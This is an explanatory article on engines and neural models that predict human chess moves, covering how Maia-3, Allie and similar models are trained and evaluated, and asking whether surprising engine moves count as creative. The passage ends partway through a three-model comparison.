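# Models of human play and the question of whether engines are creative

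## Two kinds of game program and two questions about them

Chess and Go are board games for two players who take turns and can both see the whole board. In chess, players try to trap the opposing king, while in Go they place stones to surround more territory than their opponent. Programmers have worked on such games since the early 1950s, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a design for a chess program. Programs long ago surpassed the best human players. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and in March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. Plaat (2026) reports in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game programs, that commentators found a few of AlphaGo's moves highly surprising and that some called them beautiful and creative.

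Deep Blue and AlphaGo are engines, programs built to play a game as strongly as possible. A human-move model is a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes on examples) that learns from records of human games. For any position, it gives the probability that a person would play each available move, including bad ones. When an engine plays a startling move, a human-move model can estimate how unlikely a person was to play it, and people who credit the engine with creativity usually cite that estimate as evidence.

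### Positions, moves and search

A position consists of where the pieces or stones stand at one moment in a game, whose turn it is, and any other fact the rules depend on, such as whether a king may still castle. A legal move is one the rules allow in that position. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives about 35 legal moves per position and 80 turns per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. Multiplying out the choices gives roughly 10¹²³ possible sequences of moves in chess and 10³⁶⁰ in Go, so no program can examine them all.

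Programs use two shortcuts, a policy and a value. A policy is a function that assigns a probability to every legal move in a position, so the program can search mainly the few moves with high probabilities. A value is an estimate of how the game will end from a given position. It lets the program look ahead some number of moves and score the position it reaches, instead of playing on to the end. Chess programmers usually call this score an evaluation.

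Search means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. In its simplest form, minimax, the program lists White's moves and Black's replies to each, evaluates every resulting position, and picks the move that leaves White best off after Black's most damaging reply. Modern engines skip most continuations. Developers of the free chess engine Stockfish calculate that version 15.1, when searching 50 half-moves deep, considered about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 available moves at each step.

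In a program with both a policy and a search, a move's prior is the probability that the policy gives it before any search. In AlphaGo, each pass of the search follows the move with the highest sum of the average value found so far beyond that move and a bonus proportional to P/(1+N), where P is the prior and N is the number of times the search has already tried the move. The search therefore tries moves with high priors early. It tries a move with a low prior less often, but if the few lines it does try come out well, the move's average rises and the search returns to it, so an engine can play a move to which its own policy gave a small probability.

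### Ratings and centipawn loss

A rating is a number for playing strength, computed from results against other rated players. In Elo, the best-known system, a player rated d points above an opponent should score on average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points a game, counting a win as one and a draw as a half. A gap of 230 points gives 0.79. Human chess ratings run from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest, according to *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), though the exact numbers depend on who is in the pool. For that reason Lichess, the free chess site whose game records are used in much of this research, warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions* against comparing ratings across organisations. The best engines cannot be given an exact human rating for the same reason. Calculating one for Stockfish would require a person to take at least a few wins and draws from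 it, and its developers think the gap is now too wide for that.

Ratings describe players, but for a single move chess players use the centipawn, a hundredth of a pawn. An evaluation of +1.50 means White is ahead by 150 centipawns. A move's centipawn loss is how much worse it is than the engine's best move. The engine's own choice loses zero by definition, and no move can gain anything because, as Lichess explains in its account of its accuracy score, a position that offers a good move is already good.

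The unit needs some care. Stockfish's developers now scale it so that +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong engine, which loosens the old link to actual pawns. Equal losses can also matter very unequally. Lichess converts centipawns into winning chances with a curve that it bases on real games, using players rated 2300 as the benchmark:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2/(1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns)) − 1)

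On that curve, a 300-centipawn slip from a level position is a drop of 25 percentage points, while the same slip from +12 to +9 is a drop of a little over two.

Centipawn loss also doesn't measure effort. Lichess notes that Stockfish can judge whether a move is sound but "can't tell us how difficult it is to find". A grandmaster's deep sacrifice and a beginner's obvious recapture may both have a centipawn loss of zero.

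### Playing to win and predicting people

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) distinguish two questions. Engine builders ask "What move should be played?", while builders of human-move models ask "What move will a human play?" Stockfish, AlphaGo, AlphaZero and Maia differ in how far their data and aims are directed at one question or the other.

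Stockfish is designed to win. For version 19, released in September 2026, its developers trained the evaluation network on hundreds of billions of positions, all of which they rescored with a strong network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. Those scores estimate which side stands better, regardless of what a person would have played. The developers then tune the program according to game results. For version 15, they tried nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, with volunteers' computers playing roughly a billion test games in a year.

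AlphaGo began as a human-move model and became an engine. DeepMind first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, and the network picked the human expert's move in 57.0% of positions held back from training. The researchers then had the network play against itself and adjusted it after each win or loss, a method called self-play. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), wrote in the announcement *AlphaGo* that the goal was to "beat the best human players, not just mimic them". The adjusted network won more than 80% of its games against the version that had learned only from people.

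The human-trained network was weaker, but it worked better as the source of priors for AlphaGo's search. Silver and colleagues suspected that this was because people spread their choices over a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play training concentrates on the single best one. AlphaGo therefore contained a model of human moves, which its builders could later use to estimate how likely a person was to play its most famous surprising move, move 37 of the second game against Lee Sedol.

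DeepMind stopped using human games with AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program started from random play, given only the rules. One network outputs both a policy and a value. Training on self-play games moves the value towards the actual result and the policy towards the moves that the search tried most, so the policy gradually learns what the search finds. In 100 games against the version of Stockfish that won the 2016 computer championship, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Some critics later disputed the conditions of the match.

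McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained Maia, which uses AlphaZero's type of network, on human games from Lichess and used its policy directly, without search. They measured its success by move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most likely move is the one the person played. Monroe and colleagues report that Maia-3, the newest in the series, reaches 57.1% on 884,049 positions from Lichess games. According to *Matilda* (2026), a paper on combining human policies with engine search, Maia-3 is the most accurate predictor of human chess moves, and a human-imitation network in the engine KataGo plays the same role for Go.

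Deliberately weakening an engine does not make it good at predicting weak players' moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues limited Stockfish to 15 different search depths and found that it matched human moves in only 33% to 41% of positions. The stronger versions were better predictors at almost every level of human skill, even for players far weaker than they were. People and engines make mistakes in different places, and *Otter* (2026), a paper on a later human-move model, explains that weakening an engine lowers its strength without making its choices more like people's.

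### An invented example

The following position and its numbers are invented for illustration. In a chess game between two players rated 1500, Black has just captured a pawn in the centre and it is White's move. White can recapture, castle to protect the king, or make a quiet rook move whose threat becomes visible only several moves later.

| White's move | Human-move model: probability | Engine: evaluation | Centipawn loss | Rank by probability | Rank by evaluation |
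|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recapture the pawn | 64% | +0.30 | 110 | 1 | 2 |
| Castle | 27% | −0.20 | 160 | 2 | 3 |
| Quiet rook move | 2% | +1.40 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The other legal moves share the remaining 7%. Neither ranking is a mistake. The human-move model is doing well if, across many positions like this one, players rated 1500 choose the move it gives a 64% probability about 64% of the time, and the engine is doing well if the rook move wins games. If White castles, the model's top prediction was wrong and White has lost 160 centipawns.

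The rook move scores high on surprise, meaning how improbable a move is under a stated model of what people play. The score depends on which model is used. If the model had described players rated 2500, the rook move might have had a probability of 20% and been much less surprising, though the engine's evaluation would have been the same.

### What "creative" means here

A commentator might well call the rook move creative, but whether the word fits depends on how it is defined. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden gives a well-known definition in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the introduction to her book *The Creative Mind*. She describes creativity as a capacity for producing ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. She treats it as a matter of degree, so the useful question about an idea is how creative it is and in which ways.

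"New" can mean two things on this account. Psychological creativity produces an idea that is new to the person who has it, even if others had it earlier. Historical creativity produces an idea that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had before. Such an idea is also new to its originator, so historical creativity is a special case of the psychological kind. Boden's example of psychological creativity is a girl of twelve who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her remark is imaginative even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. The chess equivalent is a club player who works out a famous sacrifice unaided.

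Programs that learn by self-play are an unusual test of the distinction. AlphaZero had seen no human games, yet Silver and colleagues found that during training it discovered each of the 12 most popular human openings and played them often. Those openings were new relative to what the program had learned from, but not historically new. Whether an idea can be new to a network at all is a separate question, and Boden lists machines' lack of consciousness among the common reasons for not calling them creative.

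The criteria also require different evidence. An engine's evaluation provides evidence about value, if value means winning chances rather than beauty. Records of past games provide evidence about historical novelty. A human-move model provides evidence about surprise, though mainly in the simplest of Boden's three senses, which is surprise at a statistically unlikely event, such as a 100-to-1 outsider winning a horse race.

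This leaves two questions about models of human play. One is what people can learn from them. A network that predicts the moves of players at a given rating, including their blunders, must have picked up regularities in how those players choose, and a coach or psychologist would like to extract those regularities in a form people can use.

The other question is what we can conclude when an engine plays a move to which the model assigns a low probability. If the model is accurate, most players of the stated strength would have played something else. But giving away a queen for nothing is also improbable, so a low probability is not enough to show that a move is creative. The low probability may also reflect a gap in the human games that the model learned from. Two people who accept the same probability and the same evaluation can still disagree about whether the move is creative, because one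 thinks creativity requires a mind with purposes of its own and the other looks only at the move.

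## Training a model to predict human moves

The probability that a human-move model assigns to a move depends on which games its builders collected, which they discarded, and what they gave the network as input. Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, illustrates the procedure. It comes in three sizes, with 5, 23 and 79 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). CSSLab, the University of Toronto laboratory behind the series, offers all three on its *Maia-3* page for anyone to download and run.

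### Collecting, filtering and balancing the games

Every move in a recorded game can serve as a training example. The model is given the position and the players' ratings and learns to predict the move played, so nobody has to label the data by hand. Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 on blitz games, in which each player has roughly three to eight minutes for the whole game, played on Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, the paper on a model called Allie, that most online games are fast, which makes slower play harder to learn from data. Maia-3's probabilities describe people playing quickly on a website, and a move with a low probability may be more common among professionals who have hours to think.

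Players who have almost run out of time often move more or less at random. In training Maia-3, Monroe and colleagues therefore discard the rest of a game once a player has less than 30 seconds left, much as McIlroy-Young and colleagues did for the original Maia in 2020. As a result, Maia-3's training data has no examples of time trouble. According to *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), a network of the same size that also receives the clock readings is 1.34 percentage points more accurate than Maia-3 on 1.49 million newer positions, and 4.92 points more accurate when time is critically short.

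Monroe and colleagues then balance the games by rating, because most Lichess players have middling ratings and a network trained on the raw games would lower its average error mainly by fitting those players. They divide the rating scale into 22 bins: one for games below 600, twenty of 100 points each from 600 to 2600, and one for games above that. They read the games in chunks of 20,000, assign each game to a bin by its two players' average rating, and keep only the first ten games per bin from each chunk. A chunk therefore contributes at most 220 games, about 1% of its total. They draw up to 32 random positions from each game they keep.

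Training a model of strong players mostly on their own games can make it less accurate after the opening. In *Tracking vs. Deciding*, Li and Jiang (2026) compared two versions of a network that receives the list of moves played but never the board. One was trained on games at all ratings and the other mostly on games between highly rated players. The restricted data raised accuracy from 50.0% to 53.8% in the opening but lowered it from 43.5% to 39.9% in the middlegame and from 46.8% to 40.4% in the endgame. The share of illegal moves rose from 1.06% to 1.82%. Weak players produce strange positions, and a network that has to work out where the pieces stand needs practice on them.

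Li and Jiang's remedy was to keep every game and multiply its training error by a weight that grows with rating and is about 20 times as large for the strongest players as for the weakest. A ratio of about 200 to 1 made the network play worse again. Their explanation applies less to Maia-3, which receives the board directly, but Maia-3's balancing similarly limits how much any group of players counts without removing any.

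### Encoding the board and the move

Maia-3 is a transformer, a type of network that takes a list of vectors, called tokens, and repeatedly updates each one with information from the others. Each token represents one of the board's 64 squares. It begins with 12 numbers, one for each combination of piece type and colour, with a one for the piece on that square and zeros for the rest. Monroe and colleagues flip the board when Black is to move, so the network always receives the position from the mover's side. They then append 12 such numbers for each of the previous seven positions, which makes 8 × 12 = 96 numbers per square.

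Attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. The network computes a score for each pair of squares, and the higher the score, the more information one square's token takes from the other's. Basic attention compares only the tokens' contents and ignores their positions, so designers have to add information about position. Distance is a reasonable guide to which words in a sentence matter to each other, but a poor guide for squares on a chessboard, because a bishop on a1 attacks h8, in the opposite corner, if the diagonal is clear.

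Maia-3 handles this with what Monroe and colleagues call geometric attention bias, which adds a second term to the score between square i and square j:

score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d + B(i, j)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are vectors computed from the two squares' tokens, d is their length, and B is a 64 × 64 table of numbers. The network computes B for each position by compressing the whole board into a short vector and using it to blend a set of learned template tables. In one example from Monroe and colleagues, White has a rook on c1. The content term gives high scores to important pieces, and the bias gives high scores to squares a rook's move away. Their sum directs the rook's attention to a Black knight on c5 that is pinned, meaning that moving it would expose a more valuable piece behind it.

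This bias modestly improves accuracy. At about 5 million parameters, networks with it matched the human move 55.4% of the time, compared with 54.7% for networks with a fixed vector for each square and 54.6% for networks with a bias that depends only on the distance and direction between squares.

The output is also organized by square, because nearly every chess move can be described by its starting and destination squares. From each square's final token, the network computes one vector for the square as a starting point and another for it as a destination. The dot product of e2's starting vector and e4's destination vector gives the score for moving a piece from e2 to e4. The resulting 64 × 64 table covers every move except promotions, in which a pawn reaches the last rank and becomes another piece. The network computes separate scores for those. Castling counts as the king moving two squares.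 The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Monroe and colleagues report that this format does not reduce accuracy, and it lets researchers trace a predicted move back to particular squares.

### Telling the network how strong the players are

The same position calls for different predictions at different ratings. Maia-3 represents a rating as a blend of two learned vectors of 128 numbers each, a weak anchor that stands for a rating of 0 and a strong anchor that stands for 5000. For a player rated k, the blend is

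e(k) = γ × e(weak) + (1 − γ) × e(strong), where γ = (5000 − k)/5000

For a player rated 1500, γ is 3500/5000 = 0.7, so the vector is 0.7 times the weak anchor plus 0.3 times the strong one. For a player rated 2500, it is half of each. Every real player falls between the anchors because no one has a rating near 0 or 5000. The network appends the mover's vector and the opponent's vector to each of the 64 tokens, so each token has 96 + 128 + 128 = 352 numbers.

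Monroe and colleagues took the idea from Allie, which sets its anchors at 500 and 3000 and so describes a 1500 player as 0.6 weak and 0.4 strong. Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid a separate vector for every rating, because few games would be available for each and unrelated vectors would not reflect how close 1500 is to 1505. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) instead gave each band of ratings its own learned vector, arguing that behaviour need not change in proportion to rating. However, separate vectors also treat 1599 and 1601 as different kinds of player.

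Maia-2 introduced the opponent's rating as an input. People may play more cautiously against a stronger opponent, or more aggressively against a weaker one. When Tang and colleagues held positions fixed and varied the ratings, changing the mover's rating altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's altered it in up to 6%.

### Training on the move played

Training repeats one cycle many times. The network predicts probabilities for a batch of positions, a formula called the loss scores how far off it was, and the training procedure adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual formula for human-move models is cross-entropy:

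L = −ln p(move played)

Only the probability of the move that the person played enters the formula. In the invented position from the previous section, the model gave White's recapture 64%, castling 27% and the quiet rook move 2%, and we can suppose that it divided the remaining 7% equally among seven other moves. The loss then depends on what White did:

| Move White played | Model's probability | Cross-entropy loss | Brier loss |
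|---|---|---|---|
| Recapture | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Castle | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.94 |
| Quiet rook move | 0.02 | 3.91 | 1.44 |

If White castled, the training step raises the score for castling in proportion to 1 − 0.27 = 0.73 and lowers every other score in proportion to its own probability, which is 0.64 for the recapture, 0.02 for the rook move and 0.01 for each of the seven others. One game barely changes the network. Over millions of games, these increases and decreases cancel out when the model's probabilities equal the shares of people who play each move.

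A model can lower its cross-entropy loss by giving more accurate probabilities, even if its first choices stay the same. Suppose 100 players face this position and divide exactly as the model predicts. The model's average loss is then 1.04. A second model that gives the recapture 90%, castling 7%, the rook move 1% and the other seven moves 2% between them has an average loss of 1.29 on the same moves. Both models put the recapture first, so both have a move-matching accuracy of 64%, but the model with the lower loss is better for measuring how surprising a move was. The 5-million-parameter Maia-3 has an average loss of 1.387, the same as a model that always gave the move played a probability of 25%.

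The last column of the table shows the Brier loss, which Johnson (2026) uses in *ChessMimic* instead of cross-entropy. It adds up the squared differences between each legal move's probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the move played and 0 for the rest. Johnson prefers it because the same player may choose differently in the same position on another day. That isn't a reason to choose it over cross-entropy, since both losses reach their minimum when the probabilities match how often people play each move. The losses differ on rare moves. If a person plays a move to which the model gave 0.01% instead of 1%, cross-entropy rises by 4.6 and the Brier loss by only about 0.02. Training on the Brier loss therefore does little to teach a model to distinguish rare moves from almost unheard-of ones, which is a drawback if the purpose is to measure surprise.

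Maia-3 also learns to predict the result of the game, but Monroe and colleagues give that part of the loss only a tenth of the weight. Training the largest version took about a week on eight high-end graphics processors.

### One network for each rating band, or one for all

McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained nine networks for Maia, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. Each network predicts best for players rated close to its own band. For example, the 1900 network matched only 46% of the moves of players rated 1100, while the 1100 network reached 50.8% at its best.

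Because the networks are trained separately, their predictions may be inconsistent from one rating band to the next. They may predict a good move, then a blunder, then a good move again as the rating rises, although real players improve gradually. Tang and colleagues measured how often the probability of the correct move rises steadily with rating. It did so in 1% of positions for Maia and 27% for Maia-2, which is a single network. In Maia-2, the ratings feed into the attention step and change which features of the position the network uses.

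A single network can also learn from games between players of unequal strength, which Maia's method discards. Because such games are rare, Tang and colleagues sampled them more heavily. On their own test positions, a version of Maia-2 trained only on Maia's source games predicted the human move 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 51.4% for the best of the Maia networks. Training on more games raised Maia-2's average to 53.3%.

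Johnson returned to separate networks for ChessMimic but started them from shared knowledge, which removes part of the objection to separate networks. He trained one network from scratch on games between players rated 1800 to 1900, then made the other 13 by briefly training copies of it on games from other rating bands. Each network has about 9 million parameters and can run on an ordinary processor, and Johnson can retrain one without changing the rest. Together, the 14 networks have about 132 million parameters, more than the largest Maia-3. His results show that separate networks can compete, but he did not train a single-network version for comparison, so it is unclear whether they are better.

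### The board or the list of moves

Allie takes its design from language models. It treats a game as a sentence and each of 1,968 possible moves as a word, and it predicts the next word. Two rating vectors and the time limit come before the first move. Zhang and colleagues started from the weights of GPT-2, an English language model with 355 million parameters, and trained it on 91 million blitz games from 2022. The loss for each move has three parts: the cross-entropy of the move, the squared error in predicting how long the player thought, and the squared error in predicting who won.

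The format is compact, since one token stands for a whole position, and it keeps the entire history of the game. Its weakness is that the network never receives the board and has to reconstruct it. Allie mostly succeeds at this. Its top choice was legal in practically every position from human games and in 99.9% of positions from games of random moves, but in only 96.6% of random positions where the king was in check.

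Monroe and colleagues argue that a network wastes capacity by rebuilding the board at every move, whereas square tokens can each specialise in one part of it. The 5-million-parameter Maia-3 predicts human moves with 55.4% accuracy, within 0.3 points of Allie without search, which is 70 times its size. This comparison favours square tokens but doesn't isolate their effect, because Maia-3 was trained on 31 months of games and Allie on one year, and Zhang and colleagues found that the supply of games limited Allie more than its size did.

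### Whether past moves help

Under the rules of chess, the best move depends almost entirely on the current position. Tang and colleagues therefore left past moves out of Maia-2's input, adding that history seemed to have little effect on people. This made training much more efficient and let them apply the model to puzzles, which have no preceding game.

People's choices depend on what came before. In the invented position, Black had just captured a pawn, and the most natural human reply is to recapture. A network that receives only the current board has no record that the capture just happened. Past moves may also reveal a plan or a bad habit. McIlroy-Young and colleagues gave Maia the previous 12 half-moves, which raised its accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Monroe and colleagues tested their 5-million-parameter network with zero, seven and 31 past positions. Accuracy rose from 54.0%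 to 55.4% with seven, and the extra 24 added nothing. Most of the gain came at low ratings.

*Otter* reports a much larger effect. Its network reads the last 20 moves in a separate stream, and each square of the board can draw on any of them. Adding that stream raised accuracy by 5.24 points, from 47.61% to 52.85%, on 1.1 million positions from rapid games, which allow each player about 8 to 15 minutes. The paper concludes that the lack of history is the main limit on models that see only the position. That seems too strong, because Tang and colleagues measured Maia-2, which also has no history, at 53.3% on other rapid games, so Otter's version without history was a weak baseline. Otter's test also includes the first moves of each game, where past moves reveal which opening the players have chosen. Maia-3's gain of 1.4 points is probably a better guide to what history adds to a strong network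 on the later moves of a game.

### Why search made Maia worse

Search makes engines stronger, but it made Maia worse at predicting human moves. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues let Maia look ahead with 10 passes of the kind of tree search that AlphaZero uses, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and additional passes made no difference. Accuracy probably fell because search shifts probability away from the tempting mistakes that players at a given rating make and towards moves that hold up after several replies, including good moves that those players overlook.

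Allie's results complicate this account a little. Zhang and colleagues used an average of 50 passes per move, with the number proportional to how long the model expected a person to think, and accuracy rose from 55.7% to 55.9%. A version with a fixed number of passes also scored 55.9%, so matching human thinking time did not improve the predictions. The benefit appeared only for players rated 2300 and above, whereas Maia's networks covered players rated between 1100 and 1900. These stronger players calculate several moves ahead, so a model that looks ahead a little resembles them more closely.

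Neither experiment explains why search hurt Maia so much more than it hurt Allie. Tang and colleagues mention earlier work in which a search constrained to stay close to the human policy improved predictions, which suggests that the type of search matters too. Search may not be necessary even for predicting experts' moves, since Maia-3 doesn't use it and its largest improvements over earlier models are at the highest ratings.

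### Scores on a shared test

Researchers can compare these models because Monroe and colleagues reused the test set that Zhang and colleagues built for Allie. The set contains 884,049 positions from about 18,000 blitz games played in 2022, with roughly equal numbers of games at each rating level. Zhang and colleagues removed each side's first five moves, which a model can memorise, and positions where the player had less than 30 seconds left.

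Johnson later rebuilt 96% of the set from public files and reran several of the models. His scores for Maia-2 and the three sizes of Maia-3 are within about a quarter of a percentage point of the published ones.

| Model | Parameters | Past moves | Search | Published accuracy | Johnson's re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, large | 79M | yes | no | 57.1% | 57.3% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23M | yes | no | 56.6% | 56.8% |
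| ChessMimic | 9M in each of 14 networks | yes | no | – | 56.2% |
| Allie with search | 355M | yes | yes | 55.9% | – |
| Allie without search | 355M | yes | no | 55.7% | – |
| Maia-3, small | 5M | yes | no | 55.4% | 55.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175B | yes | no | 53.7% | – |
| Maia-2 | 23M | no | no | 52.0% | 52.2% |
| Maia, nearest of nine networks | 92M in total | no | no | 51.6% | – |

The bottom three rows are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI that was not built to play chess, still scored higher than both older Maias when Zhang and colleagues gave it games in written notation. The original Maia's score may be too low, because Monroe and colleagues list it as using no past moves, although McIlroy-Young and colleagues designed it to receive 12 half-moves.

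Average differences of a point or two are spread unevenly across skill levels. *Matilda* compared the medium and large versions of Maia-3 on rapid games and found that the extra parameters added 0.2 points for players rated 900 to 1200 and 2.4 points for those rated 2500 to 2800. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weak players' moves are simple to model but inconsistent, so a larger network has little more to learn from them. On this account, strong players choose more consistently, for reasons that are harder to capture, and a larger network learns more of those reasons.

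## Testing whether the model plays like people

A model that predicts 57% of human moves can still be a poor imitation of a person. It may give too much probability to moves that nobody would play, or win far more games than the people it learned from. Researchers therefore use four measures, which often give conflicting results: move-matching accuracy, the probability the model gave to the move the person played, the centipawn loss of the moves it chooses, and the rating it reaches in real games.

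### Accuracy and its ceiling

Accuracy depends partly on which positions are in the test. Zhang and colleagues found that Allie matched 55.7% of all moves but 86.9% of pawn promotions, and that human moves become more predictable as a game goes on. The same model scores higher on a test that has more endgames or includes the first few moves.

No model could score 100%, because players with the same rating choose different moves in the same position. In the invented position from the earlier sections, even a model with the exact percentage of players who choose each move would predict the recapture and be wrong 36% of the time. The highest possible score on a whole test is the average, over its positions, of the share of people who choose the most popular move. McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that this maximum is even lower for a model that makes one prediction for players of every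 rating, since stronger and weaker players play different moves.

Measuring the ceiling directly would require many players of equal rating to face each position, but almost every position after the opening is new. In *Improving in chess is hard* (2025), a blog post about building a model that predicts human moves, a software developer guesses that the ceiling is about 60%, because even the same person may well choose a different move on another day.

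The system in *Matilda* takes the 16 moves to which Maia-3 gives the highest probabilities, has Stockfish evaluate them, and uses a small network to adjust the probabilities. On blitz games by players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy in predicting the players' moves from 60.1% to 66.1%. The improvement was largest where the move Maia-3 rated most likely had a tactical refutation and the player avoided it, which suggests that Maia-3 does not capture some of the calculation these players do.

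Tests at this level also have to check that the players are people. Before filtering, engine accounts and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules supplied 76% to 98% of the *Matilda* data for ratings above 3000. A test that kept them would mostly have measured how well the system predicts engines. Removing them left only 105 players in the top band.

Models can predict human moves more accurately when they receive more information. The network in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, which uses the players' clock times, is more accurate than Maia-3. According to *Matilda*, earlier researchers raised Maia's accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points by continuing its training on one person's games, but this required at least 5,000 games from each player.

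### The probability of the move a person played

A fuller measure than accuracy is the average probability the model gave to the move the person played. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, a paper on steering a chess network with written instructions, use the ordinary average, which they call expected accuracy. Marcus (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, uses the geometric mean, which equals e^(−L), where L is the average cross-entropy loss.

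The choice matters. This table scores the two models from the previous section on the same 100 players. One model knows exactly how the players divide, and the other is overconfident:

| Model | Recapture | Castle | Accuracy | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the players | 64% | 27% | 64% | 48% | 35% |
| Overconfident | 90% | 7% | 64% | 60% | 28% |

The ordinary average favours the overconfident model, and a model that gave the recapture 100% would score even higher, at 64%. Only the geometric mean favours the model that matches the players. The overconfident model makes castling look about four times as rare as it is, so it would mislead anyone using it to measure how surprising a move is.

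Expected accuracy can also rise while ordinary accuracy falls. Siu and Istead trained their model further, adding clock information and extra things to predict, such as the result of the game. Its expected accuracy improved in several tests, but its first choice was right somewhat less often.

### Centipawn loss and playing strength

Prediction scores do not measure how strong the model would be as an opponent. A tester can check this without playing any games by having an engine evaluate every legal move in a set of positions. For each position, the tester multiplies each move's centipawn loss by the model's probability for that move and adds up the results. The sum is the average loss of a player who picks moves at random in proportion to the model's probabilities.

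In the invented position, suppose that each of the seven unnamed moves loses 300 centipawns. Sampling from the accurate model then loses on average

0.64 × 110 + 0.27 × 160 + 0.02 × 0 + 0.07 × 300 ≈ 135

which is also the average loss of the players it imitates. Always playing the most likely move loses only 110.

Average centipawn loss does not show what kind of mistakes a player makes, so a weakened engine can match a person's average and still play nothing like a person. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, describes a common way to weaken an engine, in which the programmer sets a handicap in centipawns and the engine plays a move about that much worse than its best one. Klein gives a position in which White's bishop is under attack. Retreating it is evaluated at 0.00, and the next-best move, a pawn advance that abandons the bishop, at about −1.50. An engine with a handicap of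 two pawns may well advance the pawn, though even a weak player would save the bishop. Klein recalls playing engines like this that gave away a bishop for no reason and then played like grandmasters for the rest of the game.

A rating from real games reflects everything that affects results, including rare blunders. But it takes many games to measure, and two players with quite different habits can have the same rating.

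### Why the most likely move is too strong

To play a game, a program needs a rule for turning the model's probabilities into a move. The original Maia networks play the most likely move, which makes them stronger than the people they learned from. Klein played the network trained on players rated 1100 to 1199 when its blitz rating on Lichess was 1487. By the Elo formula, a player with that rating should score about 0.87 points a game against someone rated 1150.

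In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing against this network to playing against a committee of players rated 1100, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the good move and the other 60% divide equally among six mistakes. Each mistake gets only 10%, so the good move is still the most popular and the network plays it every time. The network goes wrong only in positions where one mistake is more popular than any good move, and it goes wrong there every time.

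The size of this effect is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues had the Maia networks play people on Lichess and estimated the networks' performance at 1251 against opponents rated about 1100, which is roughly 150 points too strong. Klein's figure implies a gap of more than 300.

Sampling brings back the scattered mistakes. A setting called temperature (T) allows anything between sampling and always playing the most likely move. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. At T = 0.5 the recapture rises from 64% to 85% and castling falls from 27% to 15%. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely move approaches 100%. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a network with a low temperature played better than the players whose games it had learned from.

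Sampling can also make a program too weak. Marcus imagines a model that gives 95% to the right move and 5% to some strange blunder. Over a 40-move game it makes 40 × 0.05 = 2 blunders on average, and its chance of making none is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. If the people it imitates always play the right move, the model's accuracy is 100% and its geometric mean is 95%, yet it would lose nearly every game to a competent opponent.

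### Three models on the same games

Marcus compared three models of human play in October 2026: Maia-3, Allie 2.0 (a much larger successor to Allie) and Chessbook-1. Marcus had a stake in the result, having built Chessbook-1 for the training games on the chess site Chessbook. The positions came from rated Lichess games played in September 2026, after the training data for all three models ended.

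One test set contained 28,000 blitz positions, 4,000 from each of seven rating bands, and excluded time scrambles. This suited Maia-3, which was trained only on such games. The other contained 30,000 positions drawn at random from rated games of all speeds. Each model received the position, the players' ratings and any other input it accepts, and gave a probability for every legal move. Marcus also used Stockfish 18 to evaluate each of those moves.

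| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, blitz | Geometric mean, blitz | Strength-matching grade (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allie 2.0 | 5.6B | 57.5% | 27.9% | 48 |
| Maia-3 | 79M | 57.3% | 27.6% | 56 |
| Chessbook-1 | 199M | 57.3% | 27.3% | 81 |

The three models' accuracy scores are statistically tied. All three scored below 49% for players rated 600 to 1000 and above 62% for those rated over 2600, so a 60% ceiling cannot hold at every level. On the random set, Allie 2.0 was about one percentage point ahead of the others in most rating bands. That comparison puts Maia-3 at a disadvantage because the set includes other speeds and time scrambles.

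Older approaches did worse on the blitz set. Maia-2 matched about 50% of moves, and a Stockfish limited to the player's own rating matched 24% to 40%. The Maia project's page *maia v1* describes a related problem with early versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero. Each version's agreement with people either rose steadily or fell steadily as their ratings increased, so no version captured the play of one particular level.

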